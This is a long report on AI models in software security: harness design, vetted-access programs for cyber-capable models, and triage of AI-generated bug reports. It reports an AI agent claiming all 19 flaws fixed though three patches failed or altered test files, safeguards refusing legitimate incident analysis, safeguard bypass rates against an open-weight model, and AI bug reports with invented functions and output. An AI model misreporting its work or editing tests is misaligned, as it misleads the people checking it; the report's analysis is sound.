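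The fixed workflow followed the same steps every time. The single agent chose when to use specialized tools for searching, editing and testing. The multi-agent system divided diagnosis, planning, patching and review among its agents. Claude Code had no tools specific to patching, but it could use the command line and write its own scripts.

| Design | Flaws fixed with GPT-5 | Flaws fixed with Claude Sonnet 4.5 |
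|---|---|---|
| Fixed workflow | 12 of 19 | 10 of 19 |
| Single agent | 12 of 19 | 13 of 19 |
| Multi-agent system | 13 of 19 | 8 of 19 |
| Claude Code | not tested | 16 of 19 |

Claude Code, the general agent, outperformed the specialized systems, and with Sonnet 4.5 the most elaborate specialized system did worst. Xu and colleagues suggest that custom tools and a planned division of labor made the specialized systems rigid, while Claude Code could adapt as it worked.

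The specialized agents were usually cheaper. With GPT-5, the single agent used between about 4,000 and 72,000 tokens (the units of text that AI companies charge for) on each successful repair, while Claude Code used between 103,000 and 367,000. The savings were less reliable when both ran on Sonnet 4.5. Four of the single agent's 13 successful repairs used more tokens than Claude Code's most expensive one, and two used more than 2 million. A purpose-built agent that fixes easy flaws cheaply can still use many tokens without making progress on a hard one.

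Claude Code also reported that it had fixed all 19 flaws, but when the researchers ran the full tests, they found that three of the patches had failed or had changed the test files. Expert review might narrow its lead further. When experts reviewed patches for the contest's flaws, they rejected 38% of the Claude Code patches that had passed automatic checks, compared with 16% to 21% for the most accurate contest systems. Other designs fixed two of the flaws that Claude Code missed. The study covered only 19 flaws, all in Java, so it can't settle which design is best, but it undermines the assumption that a tool built for security will beat a general one.

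Dahiya and colleagues reached the opposite conclusion in May 2026, arguing that security needs its own specially trained models. Their main experiment used five web applications with 118 known flaws, which the AI had to find from outside, without seeing the code. They report these results for Claude Code:

- With a plain prompt, it found 17 flaws (14%).
- With a browser and professional testing software, it found 36 (31%).
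- With structured procedures for each type of flaw, it found 83 (70%).
- With those procedures written as fixed code, which also confirmed each finding, it found 68 (58%).

The paper's summary reports coverage of 4–8% and 10–19% for the first two methods, which is lower than the paper's own counts imply. Even using the higher figures from those counts, the agent found more than twice as much with the procedures as it did with the same tools alone.

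But a general agent achieved that result, so it is evidence that a better harness helps. The evidence for a specially trained model comes from a separate test, in which models judged whether 150 individual functions were vulnerable. The company's defense model caught 66 of the 78 vulnerable functions and raised 7 false alarms on the 72 safe ones. OpenAI's Codex 5.3 caught 64 and raised 11 false alarms. The difference in accuracy is small, but the specialized model was about ten times faster and ran on a single chip.

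Even the best model in the test, the defense model, would need a harness to check its findings, because real programs contain far more safe functions than vulnerable ones. At the model's false-alarm rate of 9.7%, a scan of 10,000 safe functions would produce about 970 false reports.

There are other reasons for caution. Dahiya and colleagues work for the company that trained the specialized models, and they built both the web applications and the procedures that did so well on them. The general models they tested, including GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.7, are now well behind the frontier. The researchers asked to test Mythos Preview but could not get permission.

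### The AISLE dispute

A more public argument about models and harnesses began within days of the Mythos Preview announcement. Fort, whose company AISLE sells its own system, took two of the vulnerabilities that Anthropic had showcased and gave the relevant code to eight cheap models, most of them free to download. All eight detected the FreeBSD flaw, including one that costs 11 cents per million tokens. Results varied widely on the subtler OpenBSD flaw. One small model produced a full explanation and essentially the right fix, another produced a partly correct analysis, and a third classified the code as robust.

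Fort also tested more than 25 models on a short program that looks vulnerable but is safe. Several small models got it right where larger and more expensive ones failed, though newer Claude models have since passed. Because the rankings changed so much from task to task, Fort concluded that no single model is best for security. This is part of the argument that the system matters more than the model. A good system can run cheap models on all of the code, on the theory that many adequate models searching everywhere will find more vulnerabilities than one brilliant model that has to guess where to look.

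However, Fort gave the models the flawed function by itself, with background about the program, so they didn't have to find it, and the OpenBSD prompt included a hint about the kind of arithmetic error involved. Many of the models also raised false alarms on repaired code, so running them on all of a program's code would produce many false reports.

Semgrep's *Needles and haystacks* (2026) tested this objection. Semgrep, which sells code scanners, gave five models eight attempts each at finding each of the same two flaws. When the models received the whole file, only 3 of 80 attempts ranked the right function first, and none explained the flaw completely. When they received only the function, the three flagship models identified the FreeBSD flaw every time. Narrowing the search to the right function was therefore a large part of finding the flaw. However, eight attempts are few compared with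 the roughly one thousand times Anthropic ran Mythos Preview on OpenBSD. The older models might have succeeded occasionally with as many attempts.

Fort accepts that the isolated functions made the test easier, but argues that a well-designed harness narrows the search in just this way. That is plausible, though the experiment didn't include such a harness. A later post, Fort's *"Mythos" at Home, and It's Called AISLE*, offers better evidence from AISLE's record on real software:

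- AISLE found three more vulnerabilities in FreeBSD after Anthropic had finished its work there, which matches the three publicly credited to Anthropic.
- In OpenSSL's April 2026 release, AISLE received credit for five vulnerabilities and Anthropic for one, which AISLE had reported 63 days earlier.
- Over three OpenSSL releases, AISLE found 20 of the 23 vulnerabilities disclosed.

The projects' maintainers confirmed these flaws, so they are much stronger evidence than a test on isolated functions. They show that a skilled company using widely available models can find serious flaws in some of the world's most carefully checked code, including flaws that remained after Anthropic searched it.

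Public credits don't show that the system matters more than the model. They record who reported a flaw first, and AISLE had been scanning since mid-2025. Fort also acknowledges that either company may have findings that are not yet public. He doesn't say which models found each flaw, how much computing they used or how many false leads AISLE's staff had to discard. To compare the system's contribution with the model's, someone would have to test weaker and stronger models both in AISLE's system and in a simpler harness.

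### What survives a model upgrade

Studies of that kind on other harnesses bear on whether Sutton's "Bitter Lesson" applies here. If it does, a carefully engineered harness may be obsolete within a year. *Cochise* (2026), which presents a harness for authorized test attacks on computer networks, warns that software that plans long tasks for a model stops being useful once the model can plan them itself.

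Galea Curmi and Wilde gave four models the same code from a real product, first with a minimal prompt and then with a detailed prompt and a call graph. They scored each model by the severity of the flaws it found. The detailed prompt and call graph raised the score by 86% for a small Gemma model, 36% for the mid-range GLM-5.1 and 20% for the low-cost Composer-2.5. The score of GPT-5.5, the strongest of the four, rose by only 2%, which is within the normal variation between runs.

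General programming shows a similar trend. *From Question Answering to Task Completion* (2026) collected results for the older GPT-4o that ranged from 23% to 39% depending on the harness. For Claude Opus 4 and 4.5, the range was 73% to 78%. In November, *Built on Broken Assumptions (BOBA)* (2026) compared three harnesses with the minimal mini-swe-agent, using four models on 58 series of coding requests. None of the 12 combinations of harness and model did better than mini-swe-agent, and five did clearly worse.

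But specialized tools still help strong models with some tasks. In *Beyond the Model*, Hu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) tested ten models and found that elaborate harnesses gave strong models diminishing gains in repairing known bugs, where the steps are fairly predictable. On open-ended work, such as writing a whole program, only the stronger models could take full advantage of the extra tools. Adding a modest set of components to a minimal harness improved two leading Chinese models by 6 to 7 percentage points. Structured tools and helpers designed for the task were the most reliable additions, while general-purpose helpers sometimes made the results worse. Searching a large program for unknown flaws is probably more like open-ended work than like repairing a known bug.

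The 2% gain for GPT-5.5 also understates what a harness contributes. Even with the minimal prompt, DeepSec still chose the files and made the model recheck its findings. The experiment shows that a strong model gets little from a map and more detailed instructions, but not that it would do as well without a harness.

The parts of a specialized tool most likely to become obsolete are those that tell a model how to think, such as step-by-step plans, lists of suspicious patterns and elaborate divisions of labor, because a better model can work these out for itself. The parts that supply information a model cannot get by reasoning should last longer. Even a very capable model needs a working copy of a program to check whether an input crashes it. It also needs tests that describe what the program is supposed to do and, for some flaws, a particular company's rules on who may see what.

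Independent checks should also remain useful. Claude Code's three false claims of success were discovered only because someone else ran the tests. *Cochise* adds that a harness can block dangerous actions and keep its logs on a separate machine, where the agent can't alter them. These safeguards arguably become more important as agents become more capable.

A harness also lets defenders change models or use several together. Galea Curmi and Wilde ran 24 combinations of models and supporting software and confirmed 265 distinct security flaws. The best combination found only 60% of them in two runs, and 14% were each found by only one model. Some cheaper models found about as many flaws as the leading ones at roughly a tenth of the cost. A good harness around a cheap model may be worth paying for if a defender cannot afford or get access to the best model, even if the harness would do little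 for GPT-5.5.

Better models will also make harnesses cheaper to build. AI wrote more than 90% of the code for the system that came fourth in DARPA's contest, built by the small Fuzzing Brain team. Much of the remaining cost comes from tedious work on each project, such as getting unusual software to build, picking the right error detector and reproducing crashes reliably. Zhang and colleagues note that none of the finalists had tried giving this work to AI. If general models can now do it, a grant for a harness would mainly buy earlier protection, and its value would depend on how many months earlier the protection arrived.

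## Limits on who may use the strongest models for defense

A harness's usefulness is limited by the models its owner may run in it, and since April 2026 the companies with the strongest models have decided who can use those models' full security capabilities. They have reason to be careful, because the exploits that help maintainers also help attackers. The companies screen requests with classifiers, which are programs that try to recognize dangerous requests, and relax the screening for people whose identity and work they have checked.

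The October version of Anthropic's *Cyber Verification Program*, a guide for applicants, lists defensive tasks that anyone may do with the company's public models, including reviewing code, finding vulnerabilities in their own source code and patching known problems. Anthropic's classifiers may interrupt malware analysis and attempts to prove that a flaw is exploitable. The limits therefore mainly affect checking flaws and responding to attacks, which require defenders to handle the same material as attackers.

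### From a partner list to an application form

Anthropic at first offered Mythos Preview only to organizations it chose, through a program that its *Project Glasswing* (2026) describes. The launch partners included Amazon Web Services, Apple, Google, JPMorganChase, Microsoft and the Linux Foundation, and more than 40 other organizations that build or maintain critical software also received access. In June, SiliconANGLE's *Anthropic expands Project Glasswing cybersecurity program to 150 more organizations* (2026) reported that the new members included power, water and healthcare organizations. Axios' *Anthropic and OpenAI are now cybersecurity's kingmakers* (2026) reported that organizations had by then spent two months lobbying Anthropic for access.

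Partners could also lose access suddenly. Red Hot Cyber reported that on June 12 Anthropic suspended two newer models, Mythos 5 and Fable 5, for every Glasswing partner. After the US government lifted export controls on Mythos 5, Anthropic restored it to a set of US organizations with the government's approval. A defender that relies on a restricted model risks losing access to it, especially outside the United States.

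Anthropic now offers its strongest model in two forms, Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2. According to Anthropic's *Claude Mythos 5.2*, Fable is on general sale, with safeguards that block or limit its performance in risky areas of security and biology, while Mythos is for defenders and life scientists whom Anthropic has vetted. The safeguards barely affect most scientific work. On one benchmark of research tasks, Fable scored 74.6% and Mythos 75.3%. They can affect security work more. When Fable 5 came out in June, Dianne Penn, an Anthropic product manager, told Axios that the company was being deliberately conservative and would divert some legitimate security work away from the model.

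In October Anthropic moved to a three-tier application system and placed the Glasswing members in the highest tier. OpenAI has a similar program, Trusted Access for Cyber, which it now runs under the name Daybreak. SiliconANGLE's *OpenAI expands Daybreak cybersecurity research program* (2026) dates the program's two tiers, Blue and Red, to August. The table shows the conditions for access in late 2026, as Anthropic's *Cyber Verification Program* and OpenAI describe them.

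| Tier | Who can apply | What it unlocks | Main conditions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic: Defense Access | Organizations and individuals on paid plans | Incident response, malware analysis, confirming vulnerabilities | Identity check and multi-factor login; decision in about two days |
| Anthropic: Red Team Access | Organizations, up to 75 users | Authorized test attacks, writing exploits | Background checks, controlled devices, proof of past work; target of two weeks |
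| Anthropic: Specialized Access | Organizations, up to 25 users | High-risk tests of critical systems such as power grids | In-depth review with the US government; no target date |
| OpenAI: Daybreak Blue | Organizations and individuals | Fewer refusals of defensive work, on GPT-6 Sol and some older models | Identity check; individuals also need a paid plan and a hardware security key |
| OpenAI: Daybreak Red | Organizations | Fewer refusals on the newest models; specialized cyber models | Separate approval and stronger verification |

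OpenAI recommends Blue as the starting point for most security teams, but Blue keeps the standard safeguards on both Astra models. With its safeguards off, GPT-6.2 Astra broke into AISI's hardest test network, but a typical hospital's security team cannot use the model that way. OpenAI is working to extend reduced refusals on Astra to Blue customers.

A volunteer maintainer needs only a government photo ID, a description of the work and possibly a selfie. A small company that tests other people's security needs more. Without an industry accreditation or similar credential, it can join Anthropic's Red Team tier only if it has a business registration at least a year old, two testers with recognized certificates, and a recent report, contract or client reference. Approval then covers only the company's own systems, and it must apply again before serving customers. OpenAI likewise sends firms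 with outside customers to a separate partner program. These rules matter to small hospitals and utilities that hire outsiders to handle their security.

### When safeguards stop a defender

The clearest case comes from Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. In July an autonomous AI agent broke into part of its systems and spread through them over a weekend. According to Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026), staff first tried to use leading commercial models to reconstruct the attack from a log of more than 17,000 events, but the providers' safeguards blocked the requests because the log was full of real attack commands. Staff then switched to GLM-5.2, a Chinese open-weight model, which anyone can download and run on their own machines, and finished in hours an analysis that would usually take days.

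Delangue, Hugging Face's chief executive, told Fortune (2026) that a team can't have its tools refuse to examine malicious code, or its account flagged, during an incident. Hugging Face's business depends on open models, so it has an interest in making this argument. But the company also wrote that it was not arguing against safeguards on commercial models, and it advised teams to choose and test, before an attack, a model they can run themselves.

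Anthropic's Defense Access now covers this kind of work, so an approved team would probably get further today. The team would have to apply before an attack, because even a two-day review would have taken up most of the weekend in which the attacker was moving through Hugging Face's systems.

Anthropic warns approved users that its classifiers may still block permitted work. Its Red Team reviews are taking longer than the two-week target because of high demand, and Dahiya and colleagues never got permission to test Mythos Preview. Neither company's applicant guide gives refusal rates, so it is hard to tell how common such refusals and delays are.

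An applicant's location can count against it, however trustworthy the applicant is. Anthropic considers the local legal environment and the risk that someone could divert the model's capabilities or compel access. These precautions are sensible but probably exclude some honest defenders in countries with weak courts or intrusive governments. Glasswing's June expansion reached just over fifteen countries. OpenAI's program to subsidize Daybreak for essential services is starting in the United States, with partner countries to follow (Coker, 2026, *OpenAI Pledges $1bn to Bring its AI Cybersecurity Tools*).

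Anthropic's approval for cybersecurity work doesn't lift its biology safeguards, so a scientist whose research on a dangerous virus triggers them has to apply separately to the company's Life Sciences Verification Program. Someone with bad intentions can use another model. The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t* reports that the nonprofit SaferAI gave GLM-5.2 biology tasks with both helpful and harmful uses, and the model refused none of them.

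Small defenders may get help without applying for access themselves. Security vendors such as Check Point are building OpenAI's models into their products, according to OpenAI's *Daybreak Defense Network*. Kovacs (2026) reports in *Anthropic Fast-Tracks AI Bug Reports to OSS Maintainers* that Anthropic's OSS Scanner sends vulnerability reports to open-source projects that opt in, and that 11 firms are bringing Claude to defenders of industrial systems. However, the OSS Scanner reports arrive unreviewed, so maintainers have to check them.

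### How long the head start lasts

The companies' main argument for restricting access is that it gives defenders time. In a May update to *Project Glasswing* (2026), Anthropic wrote that many developers would soon have models as capable as Mythos Preview, and that nobody, including Anthropic, had safeguards strong enough to prevent serious misuse. Until those models arrived, the most important defenders could search their software with a tool that attackers lacked.

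The lead over rival American companies was very short. AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* dates the large jumps by Mythos Preview and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 both to April. But a rival's model with working safeguards gives attackers little help. Open-weight models matter more, because users can remove the safeguards and developers can never withdraw the models once they are released.

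In July AISI estimated that open-weight models were four to seven months behind in security skill, compared with six to ten months through most of 2025. GLM-5.2, released in June, matched Opus 4.6, released in February, on tests of individual skills, but on simulated networks it got only as far as Opus 4.5, released the previous November. AISI considers the network comparison weaker evidence because it rests on fewer tests. On tasks that both models solved every time, GLM-5.2 cost about $6 per task, compared with $15 for Opus 4.6.

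AISI warned that these results could not be used to predict how quickly open-weight models would match the April jumps, and at first the gap looked large. In July, AISI and the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) tested Kimi K3, another Chinese model. Their *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) reports that Kimi K3 completed The Last Ones, AISI's 32-step simulated attack, in one of ten attempts. It averaged 17 steps, while the best American models averaged 28.5. It did not run code of its choice by exploiting any of ExploitBench's 41 browser flaws, while the best models did so with about 20.

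A month later, most of that gap had closed. Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026) reported on August 14 that the Chinese company Z.ai would hold back GLM-5.3's weights for two weeks because the model was so good at finding and exploiting flaws. In Anthropic's comparison, GLM-5.3 nearly matched Mythos Preview at browser exploits. Anthropic's *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities* (Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues, 2026) found that simple techniques got past the model's safeguards in 64% to 100% of simulated tests. Anthropic competes with Z.ai, but Lambert, who is much more sympathetic to open models, agrees in *Was I wrong about open models & cyber risks?* (2026) that GLM-5.3 crossed the Mythos threshold.

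Barry estimates a somewhat longer lag in *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*. On Epoch AI's combined index of security tests, GLM-5.3 matches the score the best closed models had six to seven months earlier. Six to seven months before August is earlier than Anthropic's announcement of Mythos Preview, so GLM-5.3 may be close to Mythos Preview at writing exploits while being weaker overall.

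The original Glasswing partners had a head start of about five months, from early April to late August, plus the few weeks that some had already spent with the model. Organizations that joined in June had less than three months. When Anthropic opened Mythos-class models to general applications in October, GLM-5.3 had been available to everyone for more than a month.

Each stronger model gives defenders with access to it a new lead, however. Mythos 5.2 scored 76.3% on CyScenarioBench, a test of long attacks, against 61.7% for its predecessor, Mythos 5.1, so defenders who can use it should again be able to find flaws that users of open-weight models miss. Whether they benefit depends on how quickly they can fix those flaws. Once a fix is public, an attacker may not need the strongest model to exploit the flaw. Ament, Edelman and Barry (2026), in *AI can turn public security fixes into working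 exploits*, used GLM-5.3 and about $1,000 of computing to attack six recent Firefox releases, working from fixes that Mozilla had published but not yet delivered to users.

It is unclear how much harm the restrictions prevented. Early in October, Lambert argued that the world would have been more or less fine if Mythos Preview had leaked in April, since GLM-5.3 had been out for over a month with little visible damage. A run of critical vulnerability disclosures in widely used software, known as "Black October", followed. Lambert largely stands by the argument but is now nervous about it. Britain's NCSC also dates a rise in AI-assisted attacks from September, soon after GLM-5.3's release, though the timing alone doesn't show that the model was responsible. If the spread of these skills mostly speeds up familiar attacks, the five months of preparation were useful but probably did not avert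 a catastrophe. In that case, the disadvantage to excluded defenders deserves more weight than it would if the restrictions had prevented a disaster.

### What restricted access means for the byproduct view

The claim that general skill yields usable defensive tools at low cost still holds for defenders whom the companies approve. They don't have to train a model, and Mythos 5.2 costs about a third as much per token as Anthropic originally planned to charge Glasswing partners for Mythos Preview. For everyone else, part of the best tool is switched off. To get similar skill, they need an open-weight model, suitable hardware and someone who can run it.

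Restricted access weakens the reach claim more. Anthropic gave its strongest model first to some of the world's richest technology companies, while smaller defenders had to wait for an invitation, an application system or an open-weight release. Open weights eventually let everyone use strong models without permission or a grant, and Hugging Face benefited from this. This is the byproduct side's best reply, but attackers get the weights on the same day, so defenders who wait for them get no head start.

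OpenAI's help for essential services suggests that some defenders need more than permission to use the strongest models. Its pilot with MS-ISAC, a group that shares threat information among American public bodies, combines access with training and hands-on assistance, because many of these teams lack the budgets, tools and expertise of large companies. OpenAI's spending on this help is dedicated funding. A charity or government could fill similar gaps by helping small defenders get approval early, or by running a tested open-weight model for them to share during an attack.

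## Checking AI bug reports

A defender with a strong model can quickly compile a long list of suspected flaws, but in 2026 such lists grew much faster than people could triage them.

### What a checker does

The checker first tries to reproduce the flaw by building the affected version of the program and running the proof of concept, a piece of code or an input file meant to trigger the flaw. According to guidance from the CNCF, a foundation that hosts widely used open-source projects, an AI model may write code that resembles the target program and then attack that code instead. The attack works, but it doesn't show that the real program is vulnerable, because the real program might reject the malicious input much earlier. Some proofs of concept don't compile.

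A bug's severity depends on who could trigger it and what they would gain. Many projects publish a threat model, a statement of which attackers the software is meant to resist. If only an administrator with full control of a machine can run a program, a bug that lets the administrator do something privileged is not a vulnerability.

The checker also searches earlier reports and recent code changes to see whether somebody has already reported or fixed the flaw. Before a maintainer can act on a report, it needs a clear explanation, a working proof of concept and a severity rating, and preferably a tested fix. The CNCF says evaluating a single report can take hours to days, even if the flaw turns out to pose little or no risk.

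### From 23,019 candidates to 97 patches

Anthropic has engaged six outside security firms to check the flaws its models find in open-source software. The table separates Anthropic's May 22, 2026 figures for flaws that Mythos Preview rated high or critical from its figures for all severities. The high and critical figures come from Anthropic's update. Coopersmith's *Anthropic's coordinated vulnerability disclosure dashboard* (2026) and eWeek's *Anthropic Mythos Finds 23,019 Vulnerability Candidates as Patching Lags* (2026) recorded the dashboard's May totals for all severities, and Anthropic (2026) gives the November totals.

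| Stage | High or critical, May 22 | All severities, May 22 | All severities, November 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Candidates | 6,202 | 23,019 | 37,966 |
| Checked by people | 1,752 | not given | 6,376 |
| Found to be real | 1,587 | 1,726 | 6,009 |
| Confirmed as high or critical | 1,094 | not applicable | not applicable |
| Reported to maintainers | 530 | 1,596 | 5,087 |
| Patched | 75 | 97 | 629 |

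About 91% of the checked candidates that Mythos Preview had rated high or critical were real flaws, but only 62% were confirmed as high or critical. The model had overrated the severity of almost a third of the real ones. Applying the 62% to all 6,202 high and critical candidates gives Anthropic's published projection of nearly 3,900 serious flaws. The projection assumes that the unchecked candidates are as likely to be real and serious as the checked ones, and it excludes the nearly 17,000 that the model rated medium or low.

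Anthropic sent 1,129 of the 1,596 reports before the findings had been checked, because some maintainers had asked it to. The model assigned the severity ratings for those reports, so some of the 530 "high or critical" ratings had not been checked.

Maintainers had patched 6% of the reported flaws by May 22, but most of the reports were recent and Anthropic's 90-day limit had not run out. Anthropic also expected its count to miss some patches that maintainers had released without announcing them. It put the average time to patch a serious flaw at two weeks, though an average taken so early probably leaves out the slow cases. Some maintainers had asked Anthropic to slow down because they needed more time to design patches.

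By November 2, more than five months after the May reports, lack of time could no longer explain much of the backlog. Anthropic knew of only 629 patches in total. Even if every one of them fixed a flaw reported by May 22, about 60% of those early reports would still have had no known patch. The real backlog is smaller, since some reports were duplicates or false alarms and some patches went unnoticed.

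Reports were also delayed before they reached maintainers. The outside firms had confirmed 6,009 findings, but only 1,862 had gone to maintainers after this check. Some of the rest were duplicates, and others were waiting because Anthropic and the firms lacked the capacity to report them.

Patches amount to about 12% of reports, which is low. VulnCheck's *After 7-months, Glasswing Overwelms Maintainers with Underwhelming Findings* (2026) gives the harshest reading of these numbers, a fix rate below 1%. VulnCheck researcher Patrick Garrity got that rate by comparing the 217 flaws marked as fixed in Anthropic's public ledger with all 37,966 candidates. The share of reports patched is a better measure, because maintainers can't fix flaws that nobody has reported. The ledger also seems to miss fixes, as Garrity had found 442 public vulnerability records that credit Anthropic.

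Anthropic's *About this dashboard* (2026) defines a ledger duplicate as a flaw that matches another of Anthropic's own findings, so the ledger's 1,654 duplicates don't support Garrity's other suggestion, that other people found the flaws first while reports sat waiting. The duplicates arguably reflect worse on Anthropic under this definition, since they make up more than a fifth of the ledger's 7,349 entries and many had already gone out to maintainers before Anthropic noticed.

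Rediscovery by outsiders is still a concern, and Anthropic now plans for it. Its *Updating our coordinated vulnerability disclosure policy timelines* (2026) gives maintainers 30 days to fix high and critical flaws and 45 days for the rest, starting January 1, 2027. The company reasons that if one model can find a flaw, another is increasingly likely to find it too, so it no longer expects flaws to stay secret for 90 days. It had also left some serious flaws unpublished after the old deadline passed, and in November it gave their maintainers 30 more days. Shorter deadlines make sense if attackers are catching up, but they don't give overloaded volunteers more time to work on fixes.

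### First false reports, then true ones

Maintainers were complaining about AI reports long before Mythos Preview, for a different reason. Daniel Stenberg, who leads curl, debunks a typical early example in the slides for a talk, *High volume AI vulnerability reports* (2026). The function named in the report did not exist, the crash did not happen, and the debugging tool's output was invented. A model could produce such a report in seconds, but a maintainer had to read it carefully to be sure it was nonsense.

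Bug bounties made this worse. curl had paid for vulnerability reports since April 2019, but Stenberg (2026) announced in *The end of the curl bug-bounty* that payments would stop on January 31, 2026. In a notice quoted in TechRadar's *Curl will stop bug bounties program due to avalanche of AI slop*, the project said that bounties gave people "too strong incentives to find and make up 'problems' in bad faith".

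The reports came back, but most now described real problems. The models had improved in the meantime. Anthropic's *Launching an opt-in vulnerability-finding service for open-source software* (2026) notes that the share of vulnerabilities they found on CyberGym, an academic test, rose from under 20% at the start of 2025 to over 85% in 2026. It is therefore hard to say how much of the change at curl came from ending the bounty and how much from better tools. Christopher Robinson of the Open Source Security Foundation told Poireault that the shift across open source came in spring 2026, when maintainers began receiving large numbers of genuine findings.

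A true report can take longer to handle than a false one. According to Stenberg's slides, each issue takes hours to days of work, and better reports take longer, presumably because nobody can dismiss them quickly. Many of these reports describe a real bug and are wrong only about whether it matters for security.

Duplicate reports also add to the work of checking. In May Linus Torvalds, who created the Linux kernel, called its private security mailing list "almost entirely unmanageable" because different researchers were running the same AI tools and reporting the same flaws. People who write to a private list can't see what others have sent. OpenSSL's increase from about nine messages a month to roughly 70 is part of the same problem, and its staff don't describe the new reports as junk. Anton Arapov of the OpenSSL Corporation said that AI reports from about 18 months earlier were "appalling"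 but that Anthropic's, including raw model output, were as good as people's and sometimes better (Pogorelec, *Anthropic offers free AI security scans to open-source maintainers*, 2026).

curl responded in October by moving its less serious reports into the open. As Stenberg (2026), in *Scrutinize our assessments*, explains, people now file suspected low and medium vulnerabilities in the project's public issue tracker, where a maintainer tags each one for assessment and anybody can argue about it. Reporters can check for duplicates themselves, and outsiders can do some of the triage. Attackers can read the tracker too, which is a good reason to keep serious flaws out of it.

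### Who does the checking

GitHub, the site that hosts much of the world's open-source code, and its parent company Microsoft tested a way to take most of this work off maintainers. *Maintainers don't need more AI bug reports. They need fixes* (Wolf and Cochran, 2026) reports that the pilot, called Codename MDASH, turned thousands of raw AI findings into 99 checked private reports for six projects. A Taiwanese news report, 商傳媒's *開源維護者苦於抓漏 微軟攜手 GitHub 推修復建議試驗* (2026), gives the details. Microsoft's security model scanned the code, GitHub's security team removed duplicates, and seven Microsoft researchers then reproduced the remaining flaws and worked out a fix for each. By November 15 the maintainers had fixed 55 of the 99 and put 14 of those fixes into official releases.

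That is more than four times Glasswing's rate of patches per report. The comparison somewhat favors MDASH, because GitHub picked six projects that it already supports through a fund, while Anthropic has reported flaws to 680 projects. Still, the maintainers had much less left to do. A maintainer of ImageMagick, a widely used image-processing program, said that just reading and understanding a security report normally takes 30 minutes to an hour.

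The researchers spent about two days per project on checking. That works out to roughly an hour of expert time per finished report if one person did the work, or closer to seven hours if all seven researchers worked both days. Even seven hours seems manageable for a company like Microsoft, but it would be a lot for a volunteer with a day job. Somebody also has to keep doing the checking, since models and code both keep changing.

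Anthropic's OSS Scanner leaves the checking to maintainers. Anthropic started it in October because it could not find enough people to review its models' findings. The scans are free and periodic. AI agents cross-check the findings, and each finding comes with steps to reproduce it and often a suggested patch. Unreviewed findings have no disclosure deadline. That is fair to maintainers, but Cornelißen (2026) points out in *OSS Scanner* that nobody may then be following up on a real flaw buried in a large batch, which has no deadline either.

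The early results were good. Professional testers examined 97 high and critical findings from 48 projects. They judged 85 fit for a normal report, 11 real but already known or repeated, and one false. The maintainers of wolfSSL, an encryption library, said all but two of the 74 reports they received were valid.

curl had a rougher time. On November 5, as Stenberg (2026), in *curl on OSS-Scanner*, recounts, the project received one automated email disclosing 45 vulnerabilities, 44 of which the scanner itself rated low, along with 23 ordinary bugs. At ImageMagick's pace, reading the 45 would take somewhere between 22 and 45 hours. By November 9, VulnCheck reported, curl had posted 34 of them publicly. It had decided that 19 were not vulnerabilities, confirmed six as low severity and not yet assessed the other nine. Stenberg was fairly relaxed about this, as curl had asked for the scan and somebody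 else would probably have sent the same findings sooner or later. An earlier scan had also found what he called one of the worst curl vulnerabilities of the last few years.

Working with AISLE went better for curl. Stenberg (2026), in *A curl audit by Aisle*, credits the company with 35 published vulnerabilities over about a year, more than any other group or person has found in curl. He also praises the skilled people behind its AI tools. AISLE's staff also wrote several dozen changes to curl's code. An AI company that emails maintainers a batch of findings offers much less complete help.

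### Can models do the triage?

Models can already do parts of the work of checking bug reports, and they are best at reproducing flaws. Only one of the 97 findings in the OSS Scanner test was false, and the outside firms found that 94.2% of the findings they had checked by November were real. A maintainer who receives a working exploit can often confirm the flaw right away.

But the 94.2% counts a finding as a true positive if the bug exists, even if somebody had already reported it or the maintainer is unlikely to fix it. The figure therefore gives volunteers little help in deciding which reports are worth their time. wolfSSL's 72 valid reports led to only five entries in the public catalogue of vulnerabilities. At curl, six of the 25 reports that the project had assessed were vulnerabilities. Many of the rest may be real bugs worth fixing at some point, but they didn't need a security team.

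AI bug reports can also get severity wrong. Of the real flaws that Mythos Preview rated high or critical, 31% deserved a lower rating, and Anthropic acknowledges that OSS Scanner reports can overstate severity or misunderstand a project's security assumptions. These errors come partly from missing information rather than poor reasoning. For example, curl's maintainers decide whether it should defend against a particular kind of misuse, and an AI model can't reliably infer that decision from the code. The CNCF advises projects to write down their threat model, then give it to an AI model with each new report and ask which part of the threat model the flaw violates. That should filter out many weak reports before a person reads them. It takes little work because an AI model can also draft the threat model, though the maintainers still have to decide what belongs in it.

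Anthropic's ledger suggests that detecting duplicate reports isn't easy to automate yet, though it looks like the easiest part of the checking to automate. Better software should catch more duplicates among one company's own findings. But it can't tell that a rival has already reported a flaw privately unless somebody runs a shared system, which is one of the better arguments for a clearinghouse like Gold Eagle.

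These figures cover only the findings that a model kept, so they don't give the full error rate of automated triage. A model that filters reports can also discard real flaws, as some of the systems in DARPA's contest did when they threw out correct proofs. People would have to check a sample of the rejected reports to measure how often this happens. Until they do, a project that lets a model close reports by itself won't know how many real flaws it is missing, though it can see how much time it is saving.

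Automated triage works best when the owner of the code runs the scan. In the three weeks after Anthropic launched Claude Security, a scanning product for businesses, customers used it with Claude Opus 4.7 to patch more than 2,100 vulnerabilities in their own software. They knew what the software was for and did not have to convince a stranger that a flaw was real. This case supports the byproduct view, because a general model and the companies' interest in fixing their own software were enough to get most of the work done.

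It does much worse for an important library that two people maintain in their spare time. Anthropic's *OSS Scanner* describes the service as built for projects that already keep up with verified reports of serious flaws, which these two probably can't do. They have to wait for a person to review whatever the models have found in their code. On November 2, there were at least 28,000 candidate flaws that no outside firm had reviewed and Anthropic had not sent to anyone.

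## Writing and reviewing fixes

A patch can stop the crash that revealed a flaw without fixing the flaw. For example, a photo program might have room in memory for a 100-character caption but copy as many characters as the photo file specifies, without checking whether they fit. A researcher finds that a 5,000-character caption crashes the program, and an AI model writes a patch that rejects captions longer than 1,000 characters. The researcher's file no longer causes a crash, so the patch appears to work. But a 300-character caption still overwrites whatever comes next in memory, and an attacker may be able to choose what is written there.

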